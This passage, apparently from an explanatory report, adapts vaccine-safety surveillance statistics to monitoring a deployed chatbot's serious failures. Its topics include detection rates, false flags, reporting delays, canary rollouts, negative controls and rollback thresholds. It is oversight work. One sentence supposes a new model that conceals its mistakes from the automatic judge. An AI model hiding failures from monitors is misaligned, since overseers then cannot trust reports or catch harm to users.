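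France had a larger episode in the same year, when a new formula of the thyroid drug Levothyrox went on sale amid heavy media coverage. According to *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums*, French patients reported about 32,000 adverse effects of all drugs that year, most of them involving the new formula. The paper also cites an investigation that found no pharmacological explanation for the increase. Official warnings can also increase reporting. *Adverse Drug Reactions, Power, Harm Reduction, Regulation and the ADRe Profiles* reports that French notifications of rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle tissue, more than doubled after a warning in 2001.

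More systematic studies of drug warnings found much smaller effects than these striking cases. *Stimulated Reporting* (Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues, 2014) compared reports before and after real alerts from the US Food and Drug Administration with reports around sham alerts. Of 100 drugs, 21 had an increase of at least 1% after the real alert and 25 after the sham one. Segec, Slattery and colleagues (2020), in *Does additional monitoring status increase the reporting of adverse drug reactions?*, studied 11 medicines that European regulators had placed on a public watch list. They found no immediate jump in reports, but a gradual rise afterwards. So a routine notice on a company's website may hardly affect π, while a television story might multiply it.

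By the time Korea vaccinated its young adults against COVID-19, other countries had already reported myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after the mRNA vaccines, and regulators had accepted the risk as real. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* acknowledges that doctors may have diagnosed it more readily as a result, which could have inflated the rate ratio and triggered the alarm earlier. The same could happen to an AI company after a competitor's scandal, if users become quicker to report similar failures.

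Better detection can only raise the count so far, because π can't exceed 1. If the company was detecting 30% of failures before the publicity, perfect detection would multiply the count by about 3.3. A fivefold increase must therefore include false reports or a real rise in failures. This limit is less useful when π starts very low. MacKrill and colleagues cite estimates that national databases receive reports of under 10% of adverse drug reactions, so better reporting alone could raise the count more than tenfold.

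Changes that the company makes itself are easier to handle. Before switching to a new judge, it can run both judges on the same sample of old conversations. If the new one finds twice as many real failures, the expected count should double too. The company can't test the effect of publicity in advance this way, so it would need a concurrent or negative control to measure it.

### False reports

A false report is a harmless conversation counted as a failure. Suppose the monitoring system detects half of all serious failures (π = 0.5) and also flags 10 harmless conversations per million. That is a very low false-positive rate, but serious failures are so rare that 10 of every 11 flags are false. If the true failure rate doubles from 2 to 4 per million, flags rise only from 11 to 12 a day at a volume of one million conversations a day.

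The table shows how false flags slow the alarm. Each row uses a version of Wald's test designed for that row's pair of rates. The error probabilities are the same as before, and π is 0.5 in every row.

| False flags per million | Flags per day, acceptable model | Flags per day, doubled failure rate | Ratio | Average time to a decision if the rate has doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.00 | 6 days |
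| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.50 | 11 days |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 1.25 | 21 days |
| 10 | 11 | 12 | 1.09 | 54 days |
| 100 | 101 | 102 | 1.01 | 16 months |

If the team keeps testing for a doubled count, it will probably clear the bad model on the first day, because 12 flags are far more likely at a rate of 11 than at a rate of 22.

Even the 54-day figure holds only if the company knows its false-flag rate exactly. If that rate drifts from 10 per million to 11, perhaps because users have started to write more violent fiction, the count rises as much as it would if real failures had doubled. A 10% error in the false-flag rate is therefore enough to hide a real doubling or to signal one that didn't happen.

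A few false reports do little harm. *Mitigation of biases in estimating hazard ratios under non-sensitive and non-specific observation* simulated flu vaccine studies that detected only 4% of infections. Ignoring false positives made almost no difference to the estimates when the false-positive proportion among unvaccinated people was 2%, but biased them when it was 16%. The chatbot's false-positive proportion is much higher, at 91%.

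Researchers who monitor vaccines usually deal with false reports by checking the cases. Hospital records contain coding mistakes and "rule-out" diagnoses, which doctors enter when they order a test for a disease the patient may not have. *Current Approaches to Vaccine Safety Using Observational Data* recommends reviewing every presumed case and repeating the analysis with only the confirmed ones. For the chatbot, this means reading about 11 conversations a day, which takes little time. If the reviewers reject nine in ten of the false flags and keep all the real failures, the average time to a decision falls from 54 days to 11. They have to apply the same standard to the old model's flags, or the baseline will include false reports that the new count leaves out.

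### Late reports

An automatic judge can flag a conversation within hours, but a complaint from a user's family may take weeks, and a lawsuit even longer. Recent conversations have therefore produced only some of the reports they eventually will. If the company compares the reports received so far with the number expected once all have arrived, the model looks safer than it is.

To correct this, the monitors multiply each day's expected failures by the share of reports that should have arrived by now:

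$$\mu_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t} E_s\,\lambda_0\,F(t-s)$$

Here $E_s$ is the number of conversations on day $s$, $\lambda_0$ is the baseline rate, and $F(d)$ is the share of reports that arrive within $d$ days. The Korean study uses a similar formula with monthly data. *Near real-time vaccine safety surveillance with partially accrued data* (Greene, Kulldorff and colleagues, 2011) treats the same problem in the Vaccine Safety Datalink.

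Yih (2013) works through an example for a flu vaccine with 3.3 expected events in the two weeks after vaccination. A quarter of these should appear in hospital inpatient records and three quarters in emergency department records, but only 5% of the inpatient records and 60% of the emergency department records have arrived. The adjusted expected count is 3.3 × (0.25 × 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.60), or about 1.5. Without the adjustment, a vaccine that had doubled the risk would have looked almost normal.

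For the chatbot, assume that 40% of reports arrive on the day of the conversation, 70% within one day, 90% within two days and all within three. The average delay is then one day. The next table gives the totals that trigger the 25-day MaxSPRT alarm with and without the adjustment, again assuming that every failure is eventually reported.

| Day | Full expected count | Adjusted expected count | Alarm total, unadjusted | Alarm total, adjusted |
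|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.8 | 7 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.2 | 11 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 14 | 11 |
| 5 | 10 | 8 | 20 | 17 |
| 7 | 14 | 12 | 25 | 23 |

By the fifth day, a model with a doubled failure rate will have produced 16 reports on average, and the chance that it has reached the threshold is 43% with the adjustment and 19% without. With steady traffic and short delays, the gap between the two expected counts stays at 2 failures however long monitoring continues, so the error matters less after a few weeks. If traffic doubles every week after launch, much of the exposure is always recent, so the error persists.

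Delays in medical data are far longer. Leite, Andrews and Thomas (2017) found in *Timeliness of recording in the Clinical Practice Research Datalink (CPRD)* that British family doctors recorded 67.9% of Guillain-Barré diagnoses within a month of the event and 87.9% within six months. The figures for Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis, were 89.3% and 94.4%, so each outcome needs its own delay curve. Korean insurance claims take about three months to become available, and sometimes more than six.

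When Leite, Thomas and Andrews tested their adjusted system on two past flu seasons, they added artificial cases to simulate a fourfold risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome. The alarm came in early January in one season and early February in the other. Most people have their flu vaccine in the autumn, so the alarm would have come too late to protect many of them. It was late partly because of reporting delays and partly because the researchers expected so few cases, fewer than two in a whole season.

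The adjustment can itself cause false alarms, because the delay curve comes from past data. If reports start arriving faster, perhaps because the company has added a report button, the adjusted expected count will be too low. Suppose all of the chatbot's reports now arrive on the same day but the company still uses the old curve. An acceptable model then has a 5.3% chance of setting off the alarm on the first evening alone. The Korean researchers could choose between a delay curve from before the pandemic and one from its first months. They used the faster one to reduce false alarms, although this made their monitoring somewhat less sensitive.

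### Putting a prior on the detection probability

A company rarely knows π exactly, but it can treat π as another unknown in the Bayesian alarm rule. Suppose again that the baseline of 2 failures per million came from thorough testing, so that μ is the expected number of actual failures. The number of detected failures then has a mean of π × RR × μ. With the diffuse prior for RR, Gamma(1, 1), and any fixed value of π, the posterior is

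$$RR \mid N, \pi \sim \text{Gamma}(1+N,\; 1+\pi\mu)$$

The company calculates the posterior probability of an excess for each possible value of π and averages the results. Each value of π gets a weight proportional to

$$p(\pi)\,\frac{(\pi\mu)^N}{(1+\pi\mu)^{N+1}}$$

where p(π) is its prior probability density. A spreadsheet with one row for each value of π, in steps of 0.05, is accurate enough.

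Suppose the company audits its monitoring with 10 known failures, and it finds 3 of them. A reasonable prior for π is then Beta(3, 7), which has a mean of 0.3 and puts most of its weight between 0.1 and 0.5. The table compares a company that knows π with one that has only the audit. It assumes that the chatbot's failure rate has doubled, that the true π is 0.3 and that detected failures arrive at their average rate of 1.2 a day.

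| Day | Failures detected | RR above 1, π known | RR above 1, π uncertain | RR at least 1.5, π known | RR at least 1.5, π uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 97% | 87% | 74% | 56% |
| 50 | 60 | over 99.9% | 94% | 98% | 62% |
| Unlimited data | – | 100% | 96% | 100% | 64% |

If both companies raise the alarm when the probability that RR is above 1 reaches 95%, the company that knows π does so after about 8 days and the other after about 100. The second company would never raise the alarm if it instead required a 95% probability that the rate is at least 1.5 times the baseline.

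More reports don't solve this because the count depends only on the product of π and RR. After a year of traffic, the company knows very precisely that this product is 0.6, which could mean a doubled failure rate with 30% detection, an unchanged rate with 60% detection, or four times the baseline rate with 15% detection. All three combinations give the same expected number of reports every day, so future counts can't distinguish them. The remaining uncertainty comes from the two priors.

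The company can learn about π only from evidence other than user reports, such as a larger audit. If it added 90 test cases and its monitoring found 30 of the 100 known failures, the probability that RR is at least 1.5 would eventually rise to 98% as user reports accumulated, instead of 64%. Audits tend to overestimate π, though, because they use failures that somebody has already managed to find.

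If the company measured its baseline with the same monitoring system, it needs a prior on the ratio of the two detection probabilities. *Application of Probabilistic Multiple-Bias Analyses to a Cohort- and a Case-Control Study* uses a similar approach to estimate the risk of narcolepsy, a sleep disorder, after vaccination with Pandemrix, a 2009 swine flu vaccine. Vaccinated patients were diagnosed sooner than unvaccinated ones, in one comparison after 12 months instead of 60, so early studies probably missed more of the unvaccinated cases. The Swedish estimate of the rate ratio fell from 4.19 to 2.92 with one more year of follow-up. The analysis used the times to diagnosis to simulate a range of detection probabilities for each group, then used those probabilities to adjust the estimated risk.

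It also assumed a correlation of 0.95 between the two detection probabilities. If π is equally uncertain for two chatbot models and the correlation is 0.95 on a logarithmic scale, the ratio of the two probabilities is only about a third as uncertain as either probability. A company can justify such a high correlation if the same judge reads both models' conversations in the same weeks, but not if it compares this month's reports with last year's.

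## Comparison groups and negative controls

A fixed baseline can't adjust when a company installs a better judge or a television story brings in more complaints. A comparison group exposed to the same changes can cancel their effect, but how much depends on where the group comes from.

### Past rates and self-controlled comparisons

According to Silva and Maro, a large majority of recent vaccine monitoring studies used a *historical comparator*, the rate of the same condition in an earlier period. The chatbot's baseline has also been historical so far, because it comes from the old model. The method is fast because past records usually contain plenty of cases, but every change since the earlier period is attributed to the vaccine. *Safety of Ancestral Monovalent BNT162b2, mRNA-1273, and NVX-CoV2373 COVID-19 Vaccines*, which monitored American children this way, treats it as a rapid screening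 method with limited control for other differences between the groups.

A *self-controlled design* compares a period of risk, such as the 28 days after an injection, with other periods in the same person's records. Anything that stays constant in that person, such as a chronic illness, cancels out of the comparison.

The two designs can produce very different results. Schuemie, Arshad and colleagues (2022), in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Using Routinely Collected Healthcare Data*, used both to test whether the 2009 swine flu vaccine caused bruised toes. Based on the historical rate, they expected 3.4 cases in the four weeks after vaccination, but there were 14. The rate ratio was 4.08, and the log likelihood ratio was 9.12, far above the critical value of 1.73. The self-controlled design compared the same 14 cases with 116 cases in the same people at other times. This gave a rate ratio of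 1.07 and no alarm.

Self-controlled designs do not control for factors that change within a person over time. People rarely get vaccinated just after a serious illness, so Schuemie and colleagues left out the 30 days before each injection. Seasons, infections and lockdowns can also distort the comparison. A harm that outlasts the risk period can distort it as well, because it raises the rate in the control period.

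For the chatbot, a self-controlled design would compare each user's failures before and after the switch to the new model. This would control for some users asking riskier questions than others. But if everyone switches on the same day, a news story a week later affects only the period after the switch. Users who leave after a serious failure also drop out of the comparison.

Another option is to compare vaccinated people with unvaccinated people in the same months. Schuemie and colleagues found that this overestimated or underestimated the risk depending on which unvaccinated people they chose. Those who had just visited a doctor were probably sicker than the vaccinated, and those picked on a random day were probably healthier. Adjusting for everything in the records did not remove the bias. An AI company can avoid this bias by choosing at random which users get the new model.

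### The binomial MaxSPRT in a staged rollout

In a staged rollout, which software engineers call a *canary release*, the new model serves a small share of users while the old one serves the rest. The users of the old model are a *concurrent control*. Let z be the new model's share of traffic. If the two models fail equally often, each failure has probability z of coming from the new one. If the new model's rate is RR times the old one's, that probability becomes

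$$p = \frac{z\,RR}{z\,RR + 1 - z}$$

If the new model handles a fraction z = 0.10 of traffic, doubling its failure rate raises its share of all failures from 10% to 18%. The company does not need a baseline failure rate to use this share, because a busy day or a riskier mix of questions produces more failures from both models.

The binomial MaxSPRT tests whether the new model's share of failures is too high. If k of the n failures so far came from the new model, the statistic is

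$$\text{LLR} = k\ln\frac{k}{nz} + (n-k)\ln\frac{n-k}{n(1-z)} \quad \text{for } \frac{k}{n} > z$$

and zero otherwise. Suppose the chatbot still holds 1 million conversations a day, 10% of them with the new model. Over 50 days, the old model produces 90 failures on average. The new one produces 10 if it is acceptable and 20 if its rate has doubled. With 20 failures out of 110, the statistic is 20 × 0.598 − 90 × 0.095, or about 3.4.

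The critical value depends on z and on the number of failures at which surveillance ends. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* calculates it by simulation. For the chatbot, the monitors would simulate a million rollouts in which each failure comes from the new model with probability 0.10, and record the highest value the test statistic reaches in each. The critical value is the lowest of these values that no more than 5% of the rollouts exceed.

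The table assumes that monitoring ends after 120 failures. If the new model is acceptable, this takes 60 days, and 12 of the failures come from the new model. The critical value is 3.5, roughly that of a Poisson test with 12 expected failures. The two tests are similar when z is small, but a company should simulate its own critical value. The last column instead fixes RR at 2. Each failure from the new model then multiplies the likelihood ratio by 1.82, and each failure from the old one multiplies it by 0.91. The alarm is raised when the ratio reaches 20, which keeps the chance of a false alarm at or below 5%.

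| Day | Failures, old model | New model if acceptable | New model if rate doubled | MaxSPRT: alarm at | RR fixed at 2: alarm at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| 10 | 18 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 20 | 36 | 4 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| 30 | 54 | 6 | 12 | 15 | 14 |
| 50 | 90 | 10 | 20 | 21 | 20 |

A doubled rate therefore takes weeks to detect. The next table shows how the share of traffic affects this, using Wald's test for RR = 2 with the same error rates as before. Extra failures are those the old model would not have produced.

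| New model's share of traffic | Average time to a decision if the rate has doubled | Extra serious failures by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 312 days | 6 |
| 10% | 35 days | 7 |
| 25% | 18 days | 9 |
| 50% | 14 days | 14 |
| 90% | 42 days | 76 |

With a full launch and an exactly known baseline, Wald's test takes 3 days to raise an alarm, and about 6 extra failures occur in that time. So if reports arrive immediately, a small rollout harms as many people before the alarm as a full launch does, but over a longer period. The slower pace helps when reports are late. If a model has ten times the baseline failure rate, each day of delay leads to 18 extra failures after a full launch but fewer than 2 in a 10% rollout. A small rollout also protects against a wrong baseline.

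Companies usually raise the new model's share in steps. The test can handle this if each failure is assessed against the share on the day of the conversation. (In Silva and Maro's formulas, z means the ratio of control time to risk time, which would be 9 here.)

Vaccine trials have also used unequal shares. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* describes a trial that compared cases of intussusception after the vaccine and after a placebo. Over the 42 days after each dose, the vaccine group's expected share of cases was half. For a second boundary, the trial counted vaccine cases for only 7 days but placebo cases for 42, so the expected share fell to about 17%.

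### Which detection errors cancel

If the same judge reads both models' conversations and is equally likely to detect a failure in either, the detection probability cancels out of the ratio of their apparent failure rates. Installing a better judge on launch day then raises both counts but leaves their ratio unchanged. A news story has the same effect if it makes both groups of users equally quick to report failures.

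But a low detection probability slows the test even when it is the same for both models. If the company detects 30% of each model's failures, the test takes almost four months instead of the 35 days in the table.

Detection errors don't cancel out if they depend on the version. Users who know they have the new model may look harder for faults. If this makes them twice as likely to report a failure, an acceptable model will account for 18% of reports, the same share as a model that fails twice as often. The company can reduce this risk by keeping the interface the same and hiding the version from users and human reviewers. It should also avoid relying on volunteers, who may use the chatbot differently. Randomisation can't correct for a new model that is better at concealing its mistakes or that makes mistakes the judge doesn't recognise.

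If harmless conversations are flagged at the same rate for both models, these false reports don't bias the comparison, because the new model's expected share stays at z. They still delay the alarm, as they do with a fixed baseline.

If the monitors count failures by the date of the conversation, late reports affect the old and new models equally and don't bias the comparison. If they count by the date of the report, the first weeks will include complaints about conversations from before the rollout, all of which concern the old model. This will make the new model look safer than it is.

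Clustered failures also distort this test. Companies usually assign versions by user rather than by conversation, so one user who repeats a successful attack 20 times adds 20 failures to one version's count. Monitors can count each user once or use methods for grouped data, such as those in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models with Clustered Outcomes* (2026).

A concurrent control can't detect a danger that affects both models equally. If a new attack doubles both failure rates, the new model's share of failures stays at 10%, so the company still needs a CUSUM on total failures. The control also disappears once everyone has the new model. Keeping 10% of traffic on the old model would preserve the control, but the company would have to run two models.

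### Sequential tests of software releases

Streaming companies used sequential tests on staged rollouts before chatbots were widespread. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (Lindon and Malek, 2020) presents a Bayes factor based on which of two versions produces the next event. It depends only on the order of the events, so swings in traffic don't affect it. At a large streaming company, the test detected a bug that affected about 60% of devices in less than a second.

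Their test needs no preset RR, but it is slower for the chatbot. With a prior centred on z and worth 10 earlier failures, it needs 23 failures from the new model by day 50, compared with 20 or 21 in the table above. This is partly because it also tests for versions that fail less often.

*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes similar work at Netflix. The company's earlier canary system used tests designed to be run once, but developers ran them repeatedly to catch problems sooner. The new method compared the whole distribution of a measurement instead of its average, because a few very long delays can matter more than a small delay for everyone. With a 1% false-alarm limit, it detected slower video starts after about 65 seconds in one case and a fall in successful starts after 11 seconds in another. The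 older tests would have taken at least 30 minutes.

Netflix could detect these faults in seconds because its users start so many videos. Lindon and colleagues warn that when a count grows slowly, as with video starts on a rarely used device, usage may change during the test and violate one of its assumptions. They suggest that a test like Lindon and Malek's would avoid this problem. Counts of serious chatbot failures also grow slowly, so the same problem could arise there.

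Later work made the tests faster and automated more of the response. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) used other information about each device to reduce random variation, which shortened a streaming company's canary test. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that every code and configuration change at Meta now passes through automatic health checks, and that most of the company's release systems roll back a change that fails. The checks use thresholds set in advance, and many compare the changed machines with unchanged ones, which controls for daily and weekly swings in traffic.

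False positives became the main problem with Meta's system, because engineers stopped investigating checks that failed too often. Over one year, the company reduced the false-positive rate from 12.1% to 2.7%, partly by improving the default checks and letting engineers test new ones on 30 days of past data. Some checks do not run on the smallest rollouts, which produce too little data to draw a conclusion.

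That problem is more serious for language models. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) advises companies to release prompt changes to 5–10% of traffic and watch them for 24 to 48 hours. This is reasonable for response times, error rates and user feedback, but not for the chatbot's serious failures. In 48 hours at 10% of traffic, an acceptable model would produce an average of 0.4 serious failures, and a model with twice the failure rate would produce 0.8. The worse model would have a 45% chance of producing none.

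*Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) describes a *shadow deployment*, in which the new model answers live traffic in the background and the company logs its answers without showing them to users. Both models could then answer the same 1 million messages a day, which would make the comparison much faster. But users can't report or react to an answer they never see, so the company would depend entirely on its judge. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that canary releases have had little formal study for models whose input data are shifting.

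### Correcting the alarm with negative controls

A company that has already given everyone the new model can't randomise its users, but it may still be able to measure the bias in its monitoring. A *negative control* is an outcome that the product should not affect. If the vaccine appears to raise the rate of bruised toes, the apparent effect is bias or chance. One such outcome says little about the bias in another, but a large set shows how big the bias tends to be. Bu and colleagues built this into the Bayesian alarm rule, in five steps that the monitors repeat at every look:

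1. Estimate the vaccine's apparent effect on each negative control, using the same data and design as for the real outcome. The true logarithm of the rate ratio is 0 for each, so any consistent departure from 0 is bias.
2. Fit a distribution to these biases, usually a normal one with mean $\bar b$ and standard deviation $\tau$. The model allows for the random error in each estimate, so that chance variation in small counts does not pass for bias.
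3. Calculate the posterior distribution of $\tilde\beta$, the apparent log rate ratio for the outcome of interest.
4. Draw many values of $\tilde\beta$ from that posterior and many values of b from the bias distribution, and subtract one from the other: $\beta = \tilde\beta - b$.
5. Raise the alarm if the share of draws with β above 0 exceeds the threshold, such as 95%.

Subtracting the bias moves the estimate and makes it less certain. Suppose the chatbot has 20 failures against 10 expected. The log rate ratio is about 0.69, with a standard deviation of 0.22, and the probability of a real excess is 99.9%. If the negative controls show biases with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the corrected estimate is 0.49 with a standard deviation of 0.37. The rate ratio falls from 2 to 1.6, and the probability of an excess falls to 91%, below the 95% needed for an alarm. More reports at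 the same rate could not raise it above about 95%, because they do not reduce the uncertainty about the bias.

Bu (2023), in *Bayesian adaptive bias correction using profile likelihoods*, gives an example with a synthetic outcome added to real health records. Bias correction lowered the rate ratio from about 3.2 (95% interval 2.5 to 4.0) to 1.8 (0.4 to 7.5), and the probability of an excess from 100%, after rounding, to 79%.

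The method assumes that the bias in the outcome of interest comes from the same distribution as the biases in the negative controls. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* calls this "a leap of faith", but a smaller one than assuming there is no bias.

### Results from six healthcare databases

Bu and colleagues tested their method on six American databases covering more than 360 million patients. They replayed past records month by month for vaccines against flu, shingles and human papillomavirus (HPV), and counted an alarm as false if it was for any of 93 negative control outcomes, which included leukaemia and hypothermia.

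The researchers also needed outcomes with a known excess risk to measure missed problems. Well-established vaccine side effects are rare, and nobody knows exactly how much vaccines raise their risk. The researchers therefore made synthetic positive controls by shifting the results for each negative control to a true RR of 1.5, 2 or 4.

Bu and colleagues gave MaxSPRT an advantage by giving it the exact surveillance schedule in advance. Even so, for an HPV vaccine in one insurance database, its false-alarm rate exceeded 50% in the two historical designs that did not adjust for age and sex. With a threshold of 95%, the corrected Bayesian rule had a false-alarm rate near 5% across the designs. In a later summary, they put the false-alarm rates at about 27% for MaxSPRT and 5% for their method.

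To compare the two methods' power fairly, the researchers adjusted the Bayesian threshold until both had the same false-alarm rate. In the HPV results, the Bayesian method then had more power in most cases, especially at an RR of 1.5 or 2. It also detected half of the positive controls sooner in almost every design.

The correction made the estimates more accurate as well. Across 3,352 analyses, the mean squared error of the log rate ratio fell from 3.39 to 0.71 on average. The median fell less, from 0.60 to 0.41, so much of the average gain came from avoiding very bad estimates. For outcomes with no true effect, the 95% intervals contained the true value 68% of the time on average before correction and 95% after.

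These results probably overstate the method's performance somewhat. Each positive control has the same bias as the negative control it came from, so the test satisfies the method's main assumption by design. In real data, the bias may change with the size of the effect.

Bu and colleagues examined only one real side effect, and the result was inconclusive. An earlier study of Medicare records had found that the shingles vaccine Shingrix raised the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome (RR 2.84, 95% interval 1.53 to 5.27). Bu and colleagues applied the same design to a smaller database. Their corrected estimate was almost identical, at 2.82, but the interval ran from 0.43 to 19.0. Neither their method nor MaxSPRT raised an alarm in 12 monthly looks. The database contained only 6 relevant cases, compared with 44 in the earlier study, and they estimated that they would have needed at least 20.

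Negative controls can also correct MaxSPRT. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* adds random biases, drawn from the fitted distribution, to the simulations that set the critical value. It then compares the false-alarm rates for the swine flu vaccine with and without each adjustment:

| Adjustment | Historical comparator | Self-controlled design |
|---|---|---|
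| None | 28.0% | 4.3% |
| MaxSPRT only | 18.3% | 2.2% |
| Negative controls only | 10.8% | 5.4% |
| Both | 5.4% | 4.3% |

In the historical design, correcting for bias reduced false alarms more than correcting for repeated looks at the data. The self-controlled design needed neither correction, but the researchers could tell this only because they used negative controls.

Correcting a biased design usually makes it miss more real problems. Schuemie and colleagues compared 25 versions of the common designs and found that, after correction, self-controlled designs were best at detecting small excess risks. The historical comparator often detected a fourfold risk fastest. None could reliably detect very small excess risks at a 5% false-alarm rate, even in large databases.

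### What could serve as a negative control for an AI model

The suggestions below are proposals for applying the medical method to AI, and do not come from a trial on a deployed model. According to *Negative controls and how to use them*, a negative control must have no causal link with the product and should be affected by the same hidden influences as the outcome of interest. *Negative controls for bias detection within exposure-anchored self-controlled designs* gives the example of swimmer's ear, an ear infection, as a control for myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination. The vaccine is not known to cause swimmer's ear, but infections and lockdowns could affect how often both conditions occur.

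For the chatbot, complaints about billing or login problems could show whether users have become more willing to report problems in general. If these complaints rise by half after a news story, a similar rise in failure reports is weak evidence against the new model. But billing and login complaints can't reveal a change in the automatic judge. To measure that, the company could run the judge on the same old conversations every week. Since the conversations stay the same, any change in the number of flags comes from the judge.

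A third control is to have the judge rate only the first message of each conversation, which the user writes before the model has replied. A rise in violent or distressed first messages would suggest that the users or their questions had changed. This control is imperfect because people may bring different problems to a model they believe is more capable.

Finding enough negative controls would be difficult. Bu and colleagues recommend 50 to 100. A vaccine study has hundreds of plausible controls because a vaccine can't affect most diseases, but a new model can change every answer the chatbot gives, so other kinds of bad answer are poor controls for serious failures. A company with only three or four controls could use them to detect bias, but not to estimate its distribution.

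Even detecting bias with a negative control is uncertain. *Negative controls* warns that a biased control does not prove that the main estimate is biased, and that a control can look clean because opposing biases cancel. If billing complaints double in the week of an alarm, the company has a reason to examine the failure reports more closely, but dismissing the alarm for that reason alone would be a mistake, because the model may also have become worse that week.

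## Setting the threshold from the costs of false alarms and delay

Decision theory derives the rollback threshold from how much harm a bad model does and how much users lose when the company takes a good one away. Conventional thresholds, such as a posterior probability of 0.95 or a false-alarm rate of 5%, don't depend on either.

### If the company has to decide now

Let p be the probability that the new model is unacceptable, given everything the company knows. Let $C_F$ be the cost of a needless rollback and $C_M$ the cost of leaving a bad model in use. Keeping the model has an expected cost of $p\,C_M$, and rolling it back has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_F$. Rollback is the cheaper choice when

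$$p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

If a needless rollback has a cost of 1 and leaving a bad model in use has a cost of 9, the threshold for rolling back is a 0.10 probability that the model is bad. A company that set the threshold at 0.95 would be treating a needless rollback as 19 times as costly as leaving a bad model in use.

For the chatbot, suppose the new model is worth 1 cent more per conversation than the old one, or $10,000 a day, and each serious failure causes $50,000 of harm. If the failure rate doubles, there are 2 extra failures a day, which cause $100,000 of harm. A needless rollback then costs $10,000 a day. Keeping a bad model costs $90,000 a day, nine times as much, because its users still get the $10,000 of extra value. The threshold is the new model's daily value divided by the extra daily harm it does if it is bad, which is $10,000 divided by $100,000, or 0.1.

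In *Breakdowns*, Keller and Rady (2015) derive the same cutoff for new equipment with an unknown failure rate. Their example is Airbus, which went back to nickel–cadmium batteries for its A350 after a series of suspected lithium-ion battery fires on Boeing's 787. In their model, the old equipment costs s a day and a failure costs h on average. The new equipment fails λ₀ times a day if it is good and λ₁ times a day if it is bad. The cutoff is (s − λ₀h) / ((λ₁ − λ₀)h).

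Several things enter these costs for an AI model, and not all of them move the threshold in the obvious direction:

- Severity matters a great deal. If a failure does $500,000 of harm instead of $50,000, the threshold falls from 0.10 to 0.01.
- The number of users cancels out, at least in a one-shot decision, because twice as many conversations double both costs.
- The older version has faults of its own. If going back to it brings back a different fault that does $5,000 of harm a day, a needless rollback costs $15,000 and the threshold rises to 0.15.
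- Lost trust is a one-off cost. If a needless rollback drives away business worth $300,000 and the model had 90 days left, the threshold rises to about 0.13.

The loss of trust from false alarms is hard to quantify, because repeated false alarms make people respond less to later alarms, as happened with Meta's health checks.

With a threshold of 0.10, the company rolls back on very little evidence. If it starts with a 5% probability that the model is bad, 4 failures on the first day are enough for a rollback, and an acceptable model has a 14% chance of producing at least that many. The rule is correct if the company can decide only once, but it can usually wait until the next day to decide.

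### The value of waiting

*Optimal stopping* is the mathematics of deciding when to act if waiting brings more information but has a cost. *Opportunistic Detection Rules* (2016) uses two thresholds for the likelihood ratio, a "terminal" one for when waiting is no longer possible and a "running" one for when it still is. The terminal threshold is the one-shot rule with the prior odds moved to the other side of the inequality. *Exact boundaries in sequential testing for phase-type distributions* (2013) describes the older form of the problem, in which each observation has a fixed cost and the best rule is to stop when the posterior probability leaves a certain interval.

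After a launch, data cost almost nothing to collect, and the drawback of waiting is the harm done in the meantime. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018) model withdrawal this way in *Regulation with Experimentation*. In their model, an ideal planner keeps a product on the market until the probability that it is good falls to a fixed level, then withdraws it permanently.

In units of $10,000, a needless rollback of the chatbot costs 1 a day and a bad model costs 9 a day. We assume that the rollback is permanent, that a successor would otherwise have replaced the model after 90 days on average, and that the company updates p after every failure. Suppose p is exactly at the cutoff, and the company waits until p next rises above it.

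If the model is good, the evidence may never get back to that level. Waiting saves 31% of the model's remaining value on average, or 28 units. If the model is bad, the evidence passes the cutoff again after about half a day, which costs 4.4 units. At the cutoff the two must balance:

$$28\,(1-p) = 4.4\,p \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \approx 0.86$$

The option to wait therefore raises the threshold from 0.10 to 0.86, even though the daily cost of each mistake stays the same. The next table repeats the calculation for other cost ratios and for models with more or less time left.

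| Daily cost of a needless rollback : of a bad model | Decide now | 10 days left on average | 90 days left | 1 year left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.996 |
| 1 : 9 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| 1 : 99 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.70 |

The customary threshold of 0.95 is about right for a model with a year left in service and costs of 1 to 9. It is much too high for a more dangerous model or one that the company will soon replace.

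The threshold also depends on how often the company checks the data. For 90 days and costs of 1 to 9, it is about 0.78 with daily checks, but about 0.52 if the company can check only once more, in five days. Less informative data also lowers the threshold, because the company then learns less by waiting. If the monitoring detects only 30% of failures (and did so when it measured the baseline), the threshold falls from 0.86 to 0.67. Doubling the traffic instead raises it to 0.93. So a company with poor monitoring should act on weaker evidence than one with good monitoring, though in practice companies probably do the reverse.

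With a 5% prior probability that the failure rate has doubled, the one-shot rule triggers a rollback at 16 failures by the fifth day, the same total as the uncorrected 5% test. The rule with waiting requires 22, slightly more than MaxSPRT's 20.

All of these figures assume that the model has failed at a constant rate since launch, that this rate is either the baseline or exactly twice the baseline, and that the company's prior is sensible. For a rate that rises after launch, *Delay-Penalty Comparison for Sequential Testing and Quickest Detection in State-Dependent Diffusion Models* (2026) weighs the probability of a false alarm against the expected delay multiplied by a cost per unit of time. Shiryaev's rule minimises this kind of loss, according to *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026).

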